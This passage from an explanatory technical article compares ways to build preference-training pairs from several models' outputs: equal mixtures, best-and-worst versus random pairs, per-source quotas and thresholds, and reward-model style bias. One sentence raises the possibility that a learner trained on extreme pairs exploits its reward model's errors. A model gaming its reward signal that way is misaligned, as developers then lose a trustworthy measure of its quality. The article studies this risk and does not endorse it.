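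An equal mixture of the two sources beat either one alone. The Llama model's overall win rate was 29.4% with the mixture, 27.9% with UltraFeedback's outputs and 27.3% with its own. Its average on eight other benchmarks was 63.1 with the mixture, 61.7 with UltraFeedback's outputs and 62.1 with its own. That gain is small, but better style is unlikely to explain it because most of these benchmarks have right answers.

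Getting more variety from one model didn't have the same benefit. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, slightly reduced the win rate. Asking the Llama model for answers that differed from its previous ones cut the win rate to 21.4%. The reward model scored these varied answers lower than ordinary ones, so the advantage of a pool may depend on variety without a loss of quality.

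### Extreme pairs and random pairs

Pairing the highest-scoring output with the lowest should give the clearest preference, but it also favours outputs that the reward model has scored much too high or too low. Matrenok and colleagues, whose quantile method appeared earlier, tested this on six outputs per prompt that the learner had written before training. (They call these outputs off-policy, although Li and Khashabi would call them on-policy.) The researchers either paired the best output with the worst, according to a reward model, or picked two at random and used the reward model to rank them.

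Random pairs sometimes worked better for DPO than best-and-worst pairs. In one comparison, random pairs raised a Llama model's average score on new prompts by 0.0285, and best-and-worst pairs raised it by 0.0242. The eight comparisons covered two models, two datasets, and training with and without an extra round of fine-tuning. Best-and-worst pairs did better in six of them on the raw score. On the length-adjusted score, random pairs did better in all four comparisons on Magpie-Air and worse in all four on UltraFeedback.

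The experiment used the same reward model to choose the pairs and measure the results, so it can't show whether training on extreme pairs led the learner to exploit that model's errors. Most of the differences were also small, but the results show that a bigger gap in score doesn't always make a better training pair. Pooling outputs from several models is a further reason for caution, because the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs are more likely to come from different models.

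### Quotas, thresholds and new labels

Developers can take a fixed number of outputs from each policy so that no single policy dominates the pool. They then use the scores only to rank outputs from the same policy, so a constant bias towards one policy has no effect. But these quotas also ignore real differences in quality, so a bad policy contributes as many outputs as a good one.

The best evidence for quotas is Li and Khashabi's equal mixture, which also beat the other proportions they tried. However, they didn't test letting the reward model choose freely from both sources, so the benefit may have come from variety rather than from limiting bias. In another test, they kept the 40% of UltraFeedback pairs with the highest total scores and mixed them with an equal amount of the learner's own data, which improved the win rate further. A single threshold can therefore be useful even if it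 favours some sources.

Separate thresholds preserve differences in quality between policies. In the toy example, a threshold of 2 for A and 3 for B accepts exactly the outputs of quality 2 or better. Thresholds may need to differ even if the scorer is unbiased. In the earlier noisy-scorer example, the weaker policy's threshold would have to be 2 points higher than the stronger one's.

Setting these thresholds requires trusted labels for outputs from every source, especially outputs near the threshold, because a random sample may contain few of them. Reusing another policy's calibration to save money can fail, as it did when Fiedler applied Qwen's error rates to Gemma's biology answers.

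Comparing outputs across sources can also help a developer decide which source to use. Sun and colleagues had PairRM compare the learner's outputs with the pool's, and predicted that whichever won more often would make better training data. The prediction was right in 14 of 15 cases across five learners, as measured by AlpacaEval win rate. But the method assumes that PairRM's preferences are correct. In the toy example, the reward model would rate A and B as equal, whereas trusted labels on a few hundred such comparisons would show that A is better.

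Labelled comparisons between policies can also improve the reward model, because they expose a style bias that comparisons within one policy can miss. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports a modest benefit from a similar approach. Fine-tuning reward models on pairs edited to differ in a particular feature reduced average miscalibration by 6.9%. Those edits target known features, whereas Fein and colleagues found that a model's overall style is much harder to isolate.

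A varied dataset doesn't guarantee an unbiased reward model either. Tulu's preference data come from many models, but in *RewardBench 2*, training on them seemed to strengthen reward models' preference for Tulu's answers. GPT-4o labeled the data, so any preference it has for a particular style could pass into the reward model.

Developers without trusted labels can still use several models by taking both outputs in each pair from the same model. A constant bias towards any model then cancels within the pair, and the learner can't reduce its loss just by recognising which model wrote each output. Wang and colleagues' experiment didn't include this arrangement, so it's unclear whether such pairs would be as safe as pairs of the learner's own outputs.
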